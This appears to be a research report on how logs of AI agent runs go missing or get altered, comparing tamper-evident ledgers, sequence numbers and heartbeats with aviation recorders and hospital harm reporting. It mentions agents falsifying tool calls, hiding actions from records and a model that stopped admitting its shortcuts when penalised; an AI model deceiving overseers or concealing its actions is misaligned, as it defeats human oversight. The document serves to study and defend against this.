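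Records can also be incomplete without any attempt to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects any reply that requests several tool calls at once, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 ordinary runs, 19 records had gaps from rejections like this. Because the harness rejected the missing attempts, they may have caused no harm, but they would still be relevant to a monitor looking for signs of intent.

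### A second record outside the agent's reach

The proof by Zhao and colleagues suggests that something other than the agent should write the record. The mail gateway could record the agent's emails, and a program outside the container could record its commands. The agent must not be able to edit these records or bypass the systems that write them.

Dai and colleagues built a ledger outside the harness and measured how well it works. They put a logging program between the harness and the model to copy every request and reply. A second program recorded which processes started and which files changed. A mechanical check then compared the ledger with the harness's own record. The harness had omitted anything that appeared only in the ledger, and had added or rewritten anything that appeared only in its own record.

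Dai and colleagues fixed the rules for their main test before collecting any of its records. In that test, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations, and its check for invented text raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 originals under the exemptions the researchers had chosen beforehand. Most of those flags had the same harmless cause, and adding exemptions for it and a few other causes cut the false alarms to one.

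AI models and people who read the records carefully but without the ledger often missed the alterations. The model that best distinguished altered copies from originals flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. People voting in groups of three flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. An auditor's statement that a transcript "looks complete" is therefore weak evidence that it is.

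The ledger needs both recording points. In one experiment, the harness reported a failed test to the model as passed and wrote the same false result in its own record. The copied messages also contained the false result, but the second program had recorded the test's exit code, which exposed all 11 such cases. A similar record might have exposed some of the falsified tool calls in the Hugging Face transcripts, although an exit code only indicates whether a command succeeded, not what it printed.

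Dai and colleagues assume that the harness can't write to the ledger or reach the model by another route. In the main test they enforced this by cutting off every other network connection. They also assume that the company running the system is honest. To check the ledger without relying on the company's honesty, they obtained the model provider's stored copies of all 708 calls in the main test, and every copy was identical to the ledger's. A company that trains and runs its own model has no outside provider, so another independent party would have to keep its ledger. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the results may not carry over to runs of many hours.

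### Run numbers, heartbeats and matched counts

A second record works only for runs that pass through it, so a company also needs to know how many runs there were. Sequence numbers can help. In *aiAuthZ*, each row of the log is numbered one higher than the row before, and a verification tool reports any gap. But if the log numbers transcripts as they arrive, a transcript that never arrives leaves no gap. If the scheduler instead numbers each run before it starts, a lost transcript leaves a gap at, say, run 4,817, and staff can draw a random sample for follow-up from the exact list of missing runs.

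Heartbeats are entries that the logger writes at regular intervals even when nothing is happening. Without them, an hour of silence could mean that the agent was waiting or that the logging had stopped. With one heartbeat a minute, a reader can tell to within about a minute when the record broke off. Heartbeats take little storage. A 34-hour run would produce about 2,000 of them, or roughly a megabyte at 512 bytes each. But a heartbeat shows only that the logger is running, not that everything reaches it. SWE-agent could have sent every heartbeat on time while discarding the model's replies.

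The remaining check, reconciliation, compares records from systems that count the same runs separately. For the made-up fleet, the scheduler lists 10,000 runs, the transcript store holds 9,722 of them, and the bill for the model covers 10,040. Matching the records run by run shows 278 scheduled runs without a transcript and 40 runs that the scheduler never launched, perhaps because engineers started them from private scripts. With 318 of 10,040 runs missing, the worst-case upper bound rises from 2.98% to 3.37%. The higher bound is better because it includes the 40 runs missing from the scheduler's list.

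Staff should match individual runs and not just totals, because a store that had lost 40 transcripts and saved 40 others twice would still have the right total. A bill usually counts calls to the model, not runs, so each call needs to be labelled with its run number. Even then, a run that avoids every system goes undetected, as in capture–recapture.

Certificate Transparency partly avoids this problem because browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject a certificate without signed evidence that a log has accepted it. Someone can still issue a certificate in secret, but it won't work in those browsers. A company could apply the same principle to agents by having a gateway send an email or run a command only after the log has committed the entry. Any outage of the log would then stop the agents, which some companies would find hard to accept. The requirement is probably still justified for high-impact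 actions, such as deleting data or publishing code.

### What the new designs cost

Completeness is an explicit non-goal of *Agent Flight Recorder*, so its measurements give the price of integrity alone. On simulated workloads of 10,000 events, Bindschaedler and colleagues compared their full system with plain logging:

| Per event | Plain logging | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 20.3 microseconds | 47.6 microseconds |
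| Time at the 99th percentile | 30.7 microseconds | 30 milliseconds |
| Storage | 272 bytes | 512 bytes |

The system's reported overhead of about 48 microseconds includes the 20 that plain logging already takes, so the system adds about 27. The slow cases occur once every 100 events, when the system completes a Merkle tree and signs a message for the blockchain. Most of the 240 extra bytes hold more detail about each event, such as who approved it and which safety rule applied, while the hash chain and Merkle tree take up only 36. These figures come from a prototype on a single computer, and the only test on real agent records covered 38 events.

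A second record adds more overhead, though still not much. The ledger that Dai and colleagues tested needs about 1.08 times as much space as the records it checks, but took 2.78 times as much in practice because two harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step. The comparison software is about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for each record format.

These methods are rare in agent frameworks. Dai and colleagues used an AI model to examine the source code of 16 frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three had an append-only log that the framework writes itself, and the other 13 had no such log. A more likely explanation than cost is that developers keep logs to fix bugs and have no reason to distrust their own.

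### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*).

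None of these duties applies yet. A regulation of 8 July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A system in use before the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit the logging duties for some AI in regulated products where other EU law gives equivalent protection.

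An agent counts as high-risk only if its use or product does, so most coding agents inside AI companies would probably fall outside these rules. The articles also don't require hash chains, outside witnesses or a second record, so a company could comply with a log that its own staff can edit. Article 12 requires logs to record the start and end of each use only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. This information is needed to count uses, and it would be just as valuable for agents.

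Six months is also short for this purpose, since Anthropic took longer than that to discover its January incident.

Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. Zhao and colleagues cite a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, that requires agents' audit records to be tamper-evident. But the draft's minimum fields include only the action the agent requested, without details such as an email's recipient. A log could meet that minimum and still not show whether the agent had sent a file to the wrong person.

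### The privacy cost of keeping everything

Agent transcripts can contain medical questions, private emails, passwords and customers' source code. Keeping all of them for years would make investigations easier, but it would also give hackers more to steal and let employers read more about their staff. EU data-protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need, and Articles 19 and 26 let that law override the six-month minimum. A second record increases these privacy and security risks because it copies much of the same material.

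Removing an entry breaks the chain, so designers who need to delete content chain a hash of it and store the content separately in encrypted form. When the retention period ends, *aiAuthZ* erases the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and records the redaction in the chain. The chain still verifies and shows that the agent made a request and whether the system allowed it. Crosby and Wallach's trees also let an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else.

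Limiting who can read the content also helps. Schneier and Kelsey gave each entry its own encryption key, so a reviewer could open only certain types of entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues do the same for individual agent events, but warn that a company erasing keys must also destroy the master material it derives them from, or it could recreate them. They don't claim that erasing keys satisfies data-protection law in every case. Even a fully redacted log can show who used an agent and when, which may be sensitive.

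*Agent Flight Recorder* leaves out all of the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy. This is a loss for safety work because the agents' reasoning was the main evidence of motive in the Hugging Face investigation.

Deleting transcripts on request can also bias a safety rate. People who used an agent for something harmful have a particular reason to ask, so bad runs may disappear more often. Deleting everything after six months avoids this bias because the loss doesn't depend on what the agents did. A company that deletes on request should at least count those deletions and include the runs among the missing ones.

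A reasonable compromise would be to keep all transcripts for a limited period, then keep only the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest. Staff could still estimate the rate by giving more weight to the sampled runs. They would probably lose the transcript of any rare incident that nobody flagged in time, so the company should base the length of that period on how long its past incidents took to surface.

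## How aviation deals with recorder gaps and unreported events

Aviation uses both on-board recorders, which capture every flight automatically, and reports from pilots, controllers and mechanics. Recorders can lose power or overwrite old data, and cockpit audio is still usually limited to two hours despite decades of argument about how long to keep records. People may not notice a problem, or may not report it because they fear punishment. Much of the reporting system exists to overcome that fear, so the automatic recordings are more relevant to AI agents.

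### What recorders and monitoring programmes keep

An airliner carries two crash-protected recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and the position of the controls. The cockpit voice recorder records the pilots' conversation, radio calls, warnings and engine noise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) that the voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and stops when it powers down. Once the memory is full, new sound replaces the oldest.

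Many airliners also have a quick access recorder, which has no crash protection but is easy to download. Airlines use it for flight data monitoring, in which software searches data from routine flights for events outside set limits, such as a fast approach or a hard landing. This is aviation's closest equivalent to a monitor that reads every transcript. Flight data monitoring can find a problem the crew didn't report, but only if someone has written a rule for it, and the measurements rarely explain why the pilots acted as they did.

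European rules require flight data monitoring for larger airliners. The American programme is voluntary, and the FAA promises not to use data from it to punish pilots except for criminal or deliberate acts.

### Jeju Air 2216: the power failed first

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 hit a flock of ducks while approaching Muan airport in South Korea. It landed on its belly, overran the runway and struck a concrete structure that held navigation antennas. The crash killed 179 of the 181 people on board. According to FlightGlobal, both recorders "simultaneously stopped" when the aircraft was about 1.1 nautical miles from the end of the runway, which was about four minutes before the crash.

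The recordings cover the bird strike and the pilots' first response. Reuters' *Jeju Air jet still had a working engine when it crashed* (2025) cites an unpublished investigators' update that found the crew shut down the left engine 19 seconds after the strike, although the right engine had more damage. Yoon and Walker's *Did pilots shut down wrong engine before deadly Korean plane crash?* reports that the recorders stopped five seconds after the shutdown. A person familiar with the investigation told them the shutdown had probably cut the electrical power. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* notes that the aircraft's automatic position broadcasts ended at the same time, which also suggests a power failure.

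So the decision that investigators most want to understand probably also stopped the recording. The gap is only about 3% of the flight's last two hours, but it includes the second attempt to land. The recordings therefore don't show why the pilots did not lower the landing gear by hand or whether the backup generator was working. Having two recorders didn't help, because whatever stopped one also stopped the other.

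The latest voice recorders have a battery that keeps them running when the aircraft's electrical system fails. The Jeju aircraft was built in 2009, a year before US rules began to require independent power for voice recorders on new airliners.

Other evidence has filled part of the gap. Investigators found a switch in the wreckage that supported their account of the engine shutdown, and an examination of both engines in May 2025 found no faults apart from bird and crash damage. They also concluded that the right engine was still producing enough power for flight. The investigators withheld the update after the victims' families objected that it blamed the pilots without exploring other causes. The pilots' union and the families' representatives asked them to release the evidence behind any findings.

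The investigators had planned a final report for June 2026. In late August, 95.5 WSB's *South Korean police seek indictments of 7 transport ministry officials* (2026) reported that nobody had yet announced a formal cause. The police accuse the seven officials of helping to produce false statements that the antenna structure met regulations. That accusation doesn't depend on the missing four minutes, because anyone could inspect the structure and read the rules.

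### Alaska Airlines 1282: the recorder kept running

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 during the climb from Portland, Oregon. The crew landed safely, and eight people had minor injuries. The voice recorder was undamaged, but it kept running on the ground and recorded over all the audio from the flight.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reports in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) that the plug came off at 17:12 and the surviving audio begins at 18:31. The recorder kept only the latest two hours of audio, so someone had to stop it by about 19:12 to save the moment of the accident. The start of the surviving audio implies that the recorder ran until about 20:30. The airline's manual told the crew to pull the recorder's circuit breaker, which would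 have cut its power, but they didn't, and maintenance staff arrived too late.

The NTSB found the cause despite the loss. The flight data recorder was intact, and the quick access recorder held measurements from the accident flight and the eight before it. Boeing engineers used those measurements to estimate the forces on the plug and help explain how it had stayed in place on earlier flights. But without the audio, the NTSB couldn't tell whether anything other than noise had kept the captain and a flight attendant from talking over the intercom.

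A more serious gap arose while the aircraft was being built. Boeing workers had removed the four bolts securing the plug and opened it to allow repairs nearby. Company rules required a removal record, which would also have led to an inspection after the plug was closed. Nobody created the record or inspected the plug, and the aircraft left the factory without the bolts. None of the personnel said they knew who had opened it. Keeping data for longer or using a tamper-evident log could not have preserved a record that never existed, although a factory photograph did show the closed plug with its hardware missing.

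### Why near misses lose their audio

Power loss in a severe crash normally saves the voice recording, because it stops the recorder before new sound can replace the old. After a near miss, the aircraft usually lands and may take off again with the recorder still running, so new sound can replace the audio of the incident. Audio of a near miss is therefore less likely to survive than audio of a disaster, even though the near-miss audio could have helped prevent a disaster.

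The NTSB lists 22 of its investigations since October 2018 that were hindered by overwritten audio. Ten concerned runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it shouldn't be. The NTSB learned of three of those ten late. The list can't be used to calculate how often audio is lost, because it doesn't include the number of investigations with usable audio. But it shows that keeping an automatic recording often depends on someone reporting the event promptly. In July 2017, for example, an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway in San Francisco and flew over other aircraft waiting there. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious the event was, the recorder had overwritten the pilots' conversation.

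One remedy is to get people to save the recording sooner. In 2002 the NTSB asked the FAA to require operators to switch off the recorder straight after a reportable event. The FAA advised operators to do so the next year, but the losses continued. In February 2023, both aircraft in a near collision in Austin, Texas, kept operating, and their recorders overwrote the recordings. After its own accident, Alaska Airlines made dispatchers and maintenance controllers responsible for saving the audio too, which seems sensible because a crew that has just handled an emergency could easily forget.

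The other remedy is to keep longer recordings. The NTSB called for 25-hour voice recorders in 2018, and international standards have required them on new large commercial aircraft since 2021. A 2024 US law required them on airliners built from May 2025 and on existing ones by May 2030. The FAA rule of February 2026 extends the requirement to other newly built aircraft that must carry a voice recorder, with the last deadline in 2029. A 25-hour unit costs at most about $5,200 more than a two-hour one.

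A 25-hour recording would have been ample for the Alaska flight. It wouldn't have helped in the Jeju case, and it may be too short when a report takes days to arrive. Companies that delete agent transcripts on a schedule can similarly either keep them longer or rely on staff to recognise an incident before the deadline. The aviation experience suggests that keeping them longer is more reliable.

### SilkAir 185: two readings of the same silence

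On 19 December 1997, a SilkAir Boeing 737-300 flying from Jakarta to Singapore dived from cruising height into the Musi River in Indonesia, killing all 104 people on board. The voice recorder had stopped several minutes before the dive, shortly after the captain indicated that he was leaving the cockpit. The flight data recorder stopped about six minutes later, also before the dive, so neither recorder captured it.

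The NTSB, which assisted the Indonesian investigation, concluded that someone had probably disconnected the voice recorder on purpose. Pilots can pull the recorders' circuit breakers, and the aircraft still had electrical power, since radar kept receiving its transponder signals after both recorders stopped. The NTSB also concluded that the dive was most consistent with deliberate control inputs, probably by the captain.

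Indonesia's investigators did not accept that the evidence established this. A recorder can also stop because of an internal fault or a broken wire, and the impact had destroyed most of the physical evidence that might have settled the question. They gave no cause in their final report in 2000. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury, which did not hear the investigators' conclusions, blamed a defective valve in the rudder controls and awarded damages against its manufacturer. A faulty valve could explain a dive, but the two recorders stopping beforehand would need a separate explanation.

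Deliberate action would explain more of the evidence with a single cause. Two unrelated recorder faults within minutes of each other, followed by a fatal dive, would be a remarkable coincidence. But a single developing electrical fault could have affected both recorders, and the gap is not direct evidence of who was at the controls. How strongly the gap is evidence against the captain depends on how often recorders stop for innocent reasons, and the same is true of an AI agent whose transcript breaks off.

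Pulling a circuit breaker could have saved the Alaska audio, but someone may have used the same kind of breaker to stop SilkAir's recorders. Pilots need access to breakers because electrical faults can start fires. An AI agent has no comparable need to control its own logger, so a company can deny it that control with much less downside.

### How the Aviation Safety Reporting System works

Recorders capture little of what people notice, misunderstand or nearly do wrong. In December 1974, a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about the approach. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning. The FAA responded in 1975 with a national reporting programme.

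Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the FAA, which could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA, a research agency with no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

A reporter gives a name and contact details on a strip attached to the report. NASA's analysts can call the reporter with questions before they stamp the strip with the date and return it. This gives the reporter proof of filing and leaves NASA with no record of the name. Analysts remove details that could identify the people or company involved before they add a report to the public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it.

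The FAA also offers limited protection from penalties. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
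- The person can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The promise of confidentiality also doesn't cover accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of these to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. The system therefore works best for honest mistakes that ended without serious harm.

The ten-day rule encourages people to report while they still remember what happened, and it stops pilots from waiting to see whether the FAA opens a case. However, the protection is most useful to people who expect to be caught. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude while a controller is watching has a strong reason to report it, but gains much less from reporting a mistake that nobody noticed.

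### Why report counts are not event rates

NASA warns users of the ASRS database not to calculate how common a problem is from the number of reports. Reporting is voluntary, and people differ in how much they know about the system and how willing they are to use it. If one region has twice as many reported near collisions as another, its pilots may simply be more used to reporting. NASA treats the count as a lower limit, so 800 reported events of some kind would mean that at least 800 took place, provided none was counted twice.

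A rise in reports can be good news. In 2001 Denmark introduced confidential reporting and protection from punishment for its air traffic controllers. The Global Aviation Information Network, an industry group, later said reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. A change in safety can't explain a 60-fold increase. Some of it probably came from a wider range of reportable events, so controllers had not necessarily been hiding 98% of such incidents. When the conditions for reporting change, a trend in reports can be useless as a measure of safety.

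### How many events go unreported?

An airline can measure underreporting by comparing crew reports with its flight data. If the monitoring software finds 200 hard landings and crews reported 50 of them, the reporting rate is 25%, at least for landings that exceeded the software's limit. The method works well for events that show clearly in the data, but poorly for those that don't, such as a misunderstood instruction that the crew corrected in time. Airlines rarely publish such comparisons, partly because their agreements with pilots restrict use of the data.

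Bird strikes offer a rough public benchmark for underreporting. The biologist Richard Dolbeer compared strike records kept by airlines and airports with the FAA's largely voluntary database. He estimated that about 20% of strikes at larger US airports reached the database in the early 1990s and about 39% in 2004–2008. Strikes that damaged an aircraft were more likely to reach it, so a rate of serious harm calculated only from reported strikes would be too high. The made-up fleet had the opposite bias, because its worst runs were the most likely to be missing from the records.

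For the National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS), a NASA contractor telephoned a sample of pilots rather than waiting for reports. It asked how many hours they had flown recently and how many times various events had happened to them. Between 2001 and 2004 it interviewed more than 20,000 airline pilots, and about 80% of those it contacted took part. This method largely removes the bias that arises when pilots choose whether to report, and dividing events by hours flown gives a rate.

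In 2007 the Associated Press revealed that NASA had refused to release the results. An official had written that they could damage public confidence in airlines and hurt their business. A person familiar with the survey told the AP that it found at least twice as many bird strikes, near collisions and runway incursions as other government monitoring did. After an outcry in Congress, NASA released an edited version of the data on December 31.

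The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, apologised for the reason given for withholding the data but disputed the survey's accuracy. He told Congress that it implied about four times as many engine failures as official records showed. Airlines can hardly overlook an engine failure, so he thought the survey was wrong. If it exaggerated every kind of event fourfold, finding twice as many near collisions would be no evidence of underreporting. But pilots may have counted partial losses of power as failures, in which case the comparison is weak evidence of how accurately they counted near collisions.

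Several other errors could inflate the numbers. People often remember events as more recent than they were, which adds older events to the period in question. Two pilots share a cockpit, so up to four can report the same near collision between two airliners. Dividing by each pilot's hours corrects for the shared cockpit, but the same near collision can still be counted twice, once for each aircraft.

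In 2009, the Government Accountability Office found that the survey's planning and design followed generally accepted principles, but noted limits on what analysts could do with the data. The National Research Council reported the same year that the sample contained too many pilots of large aircraft and that a worrying number of answers were implausible. It advised against using the data to calculate rates or trends. The two outside reviews are compatible, because a well-planned survey can still produce poor data.

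The survey is therefore weak evidence for a factor of two. Surveying a random sample of people is still a good idea, because it reveals events that nobody reported voluntarily. The survey would have been far more useful if NASA had first tested the answers against flight data for events that recorders measure well, such as hard landings.

### Mandatory reports and just culture in Europe

Since November 2015, European Union Regulation 376/2014 has required pilots, controllers, engineers and other aviation staff to report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. Their organisation then has up to 72 hours to notify the authorities. It must also analyse the event and, if it finds a safety risk, send its first results within 30 days. Staff can report anything else voluntarily.

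A duty to report is hard to enforce when nobody else knows about the event. The regulation therefore combines it with "just culture", which means that staff are not punished for actions that fit their training and experience, but can be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of a report except in those cases, and the authorities keep names out of their databases. Staff can complain to a national body if an employer breaks these rules.

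The protection has limits. National criminal law still applies, so a prosecutor may act after an accident whatever the employer promises. Someone also has to decide what counts as gross negligence, and usually knows by then how the event ended. A worker who is unsure whether a mistake would count may still keep quiet. The duty to report makes silence riskier than it would be under a voluntary system, but the number of reports still doesn't show how often events occur.

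### Which protections would work for software?

Most of these protections would still be useful for the people who run AI agents. An engineer who switched off an agent's permission checks may fear being fired, as a pilot fears losing a licence. If engineers could report confidentially to someone outside their management, and were protected when they made honest mistakes, their reports could reveal unlogged runs that no monitor can find. A legal duty to report would add pressure on companies, which have commercial reasons to stay silent even when their staff do not.

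An agent has no licence or salary to lose, and it hasn't been established that current models fear punishment as people do. But if developers penalise a model whenever it admits misbehaviour, it may learn to stop admitting it, as Google's model did with its shortcuts. To protect reports, developers would therefore have to keep them out of the training penalty. Promising protection in the agent's instructions would probably matter much less.

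Removing identities makes little sense for agents, because thousands of copies may share the same fault and investigators need to know which model, version and settings produced it. The company can remove details about users while keeping everything about the agent. An agent also doesn't need ten days to decide whether to report, since software can require a report before each run ends. A deadline would mainly help preserve evidence, which the system can overwrite before a late report arrives, as happened to Alaska's cockpit audio.

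NASA's role in ASRS reassures pilots, but an independent receiver for an AI agent's reports would help mainly by protecting them from a company that might ignore or withhold them. Independence from the regulator isn't enough for that. NASA is independent of the aviation regulator, yet it held back its own pilot survey to protect airlines.

Aviation's approach to reporting fits AI agents least well when the misbehaviour is deliberate. Neither ASRS nor just culture protects people who break rules on purpose, since aviation can usually assume that its staff want the flight to end safely. With agents, deliberate misbehaviour is among the things a company most needs to count, and an agent that intends to hide its actions has no reason to report them honestly. Investigators also found no agent in the Hugging Face attack that alerted people to what the others were doing. Self-reports may still help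 find mistakes that an agent is willing to disclose, but to find what it won't disclose, companies need records outside its control.

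## How medicine measures and corrects underreporting

A hospital keeps a chart for every patient, whether or not anyone files an incident report. Researchers can therefore search a random sample of charts for harm and check how much of it staff reported. Such studies have found that staff report only a small minority of harmful events and often fail to report the most serious ones. The people who gave the care also write the charts, so the check isn't fully independent, but it is better than anything most companies have for their AI agents.

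### Tracing 293 events back to the reporting system

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) describes a national study by the US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General. The office took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans, who left hospital in October 2008. Doctors reviewed the 420 cases flagged by a first screening and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The office then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded these events. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had recorded 40 (14%).

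Staff were no more likely to report serious harm. They had reported only two of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after treatment with blood thinners.

The type of event mattered much more. Staff reported every fall, but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. A fall happens in a moment and hospitals train staff to report it, while an infection develops over days and may look like part of the illness. A hospital that set its priorities from these reports would spend too much on preventing falls and too little on catheter safety.

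Hospital administrators thought staff had not recognised most of the unreported events as reportable. These unrecognised events made up 62% of all events and included expected side effects and harm without any obvious error. Another 25% of events went unreported even though they were of a kind that staff usually report. Reporting all of these would have raised the share of events reported from 14% to 38%. By this account, fear of punishment matters less in hospitals than in aviation. But the administrators were guessing at the staff's reasons, and they may not have wanted to suggest that staff were afraid of them.

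The 14% could be somewhat too low, because hospitals had to search for reports that were about two years old and may have missed some. It could also be too high, because the chart review can't have found every harmful event.

Outside inspections were unlikely to expose the gap. Officials at the three organisations that accredited hospitals said their inspectors looked at how a hospital used its reports and rarely examined how it collected them. A hospital that used its reports well could therefore pass even if its staff filed very few.

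### Did hospitals improve in ten years?

The office repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, reports that hospitals failed to capture half of the harm events. In a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, Maxwell (2025) says the change since the 2012 report "suggests improvement". Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that the office couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured another 16% of events.

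| | Patients from October 2008 | Patients from October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events found in charts | 302 | 299 |
| Events hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | none | 16% |
| Delay before the survey | about 2 years | about 5 years |

The missing answers alone can't explain the difference in capture rates. Even if hospitals had captured every event they gave no answer about in the earlier study, the rate would have been only 16%. If they had captured none of the unanswered or unclear events in the later study, it would still have been 31%.

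A bigger difficulty is that the two studies measured slightly different things. The earlier study covered incident reporting systems, including specialised ones such as infection logs. The later study covered "incident reporting or other surveillance systems". In the earlier study, staff had noticed 24 of the 40 captured events while caring for the patient. In the later one, hospitals most often found captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%).

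So hospitals probably know about more of the harm they cause than before, but staff may be no more willing to report it. Much of the gain could have come from searching records, which doesn't depend on that willingness. That would be encouraging for companies that run AI agents, because they can search transcripts more easily than hospitals can search charts.

Reports can also go missing after a hospital has captured an event. Maxwell found that federal or state rules required hospitals to pass on 15 of the 94 captured events, but they passed on only five. Some staff had misunderstood the rules. One hospital left out a gut infection because it believed the patient already had the infection on arrival, but the reviewing doctors found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission.

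Even obvious events can go unreported when the law requires reporting them. Hospital staff reported every fall in the 2008 sample, but nursing homes failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and a hospital stay, according to a September 2025 report listed in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events*. Nursing homes have a reason to leave falls out because their fall reports feed a public comparison website.

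The office recommended a shared list of reportable events in 2012 and was still asking federal agencies to agree on definitions of harm in 2025. It also recommended that inspectors give more weight to how hospitals track harm, but no one had carried out that recommendation when the office closed it in November 2025.

### The Global Trigger Tool, step by step

Reading whole charts takes too long for routine use. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement, an American non-profit organisation, developed a faster method called the Global Trigger Tool, and nurses in the first Inspector General study used a modified version of it. Griffin and Resar (2009), in *IHI Global Trigger Tool for Measuring Adverse Events*, set out the procedure:

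1. Every two weeks, the hospital draws ten records at random from adults who stayed at least 24 hours. It chooses patients who left more than 30 days ago, so that reviewers can see whether they had to come back.
2. Two reviewers, usually nurses, separately search each record for triggers, which are clues that harm may have occurred. Examples are a blood transfusion, a very low blood sugar reading, and a dose of vitamin K, which counteracts some blood thinners.
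3. When reviewers find a trigger, they read the nearby notes to see whether care harmed the patient. Vitamin K alone doesn't count as harm, but vitamin K given to a patient who was bleeding from too much blood thinner does.
4. The reviewers grade each harm on a five-level scale that includes temporary harm, permanent harm and death, then compare their findings and agree on a list.
5. A doctor who has not reviewed the records checks the list with them and makes the final decision.
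6. The hospital calculates the number of harms per 1,000 patient-days and plots it over time.

Reviewers spend at most 20 minutes on each record. Early testers tended to choose short, easy records, which made the sample less random. The limit removes the reason to avoid long records, but reviewers will miss more of the harm in them. Griffin and Resar accept this because the tool is meant to track a rate over time, not to find every event. The rate could still mislead if patients' stays became much longer, since reviewers would miss a larger share of the harm.

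A sample of ten records is also too small to interpret alone. A hospital that averages five harms per sample could easily find two in one fortnight and eight in the next by chance.

Reviewers agree with each other fairly well. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review in which they agreed 83% to 94% of the time. Their average kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement.

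The same approach would suit agent transcripts. A trigger might be a file that someone restored from backup or a code change that someone reversed the next day. Software could easily find these triggers, and people would then read only the relevant part of each transcript.

### Three methods on the same 795 charts

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared the tool with two common alternatives, using 795 random records from three large US hospitals with well-established safety programmes. The alternatives were each hospital's voluntary reports and the Patient Safety Indicators, which are automatic searches of the diagnosis codes that hospitals assign when patients leave.

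| Method | Events found | Of these, permanent harm, life-saving treatment or death |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 26 |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5 |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 2 |

The reported total of 393 events is the sum of the three counts, so either no event was found by more than one method or some events were counted more than once. If there was no overlap, the trigger tool missed all four of the events that staff had reported, including two that caused permanent harm. In that case, voluntary reports would be worth keeping even though they made up only 1% of the total.

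At one hospital, a local team also read everything available about the same patients, including their records from before and after the stay. Compared with this fuller review, the trigger tool identified 94.9% of the patients who had been harmed, the diagnosis codes 5.8% and voluntary reports none. The institute that developed the tool partly funded the study, and all of the study's authors had ties to it. Those ties call for caution about the 94.9%, but they could hardly explain a gap of 354 to four.

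Other comparisons also found very low voluntary reporting. A 2016 review cited in the Estonian study estimated that voluntary reports covered about 4% of the events found with triggers. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues (2014), in *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, reviewed 20 random records a month for four years at a Swedish hospital and found that staff had reported 6.3% of the harmful events. The Inspector General's 14% is higher partly because it includes events recorded in specialised systems such as infection logs.

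### Harm that never entered the chart

The trigger tool finds only harm that was documented. If a nurse gives the wrong dose, the patient feels faint for an hour and nobody writes it down, reviewers will miss it. Classen and colleagues note that researchers who watch care directly find more harm than those who read charts afterwards, and conclude that the true rate is probably higher than the one they measured. Their 94.9% figure doesn't account for unrecorded harm, because the fuller review also relied on records.

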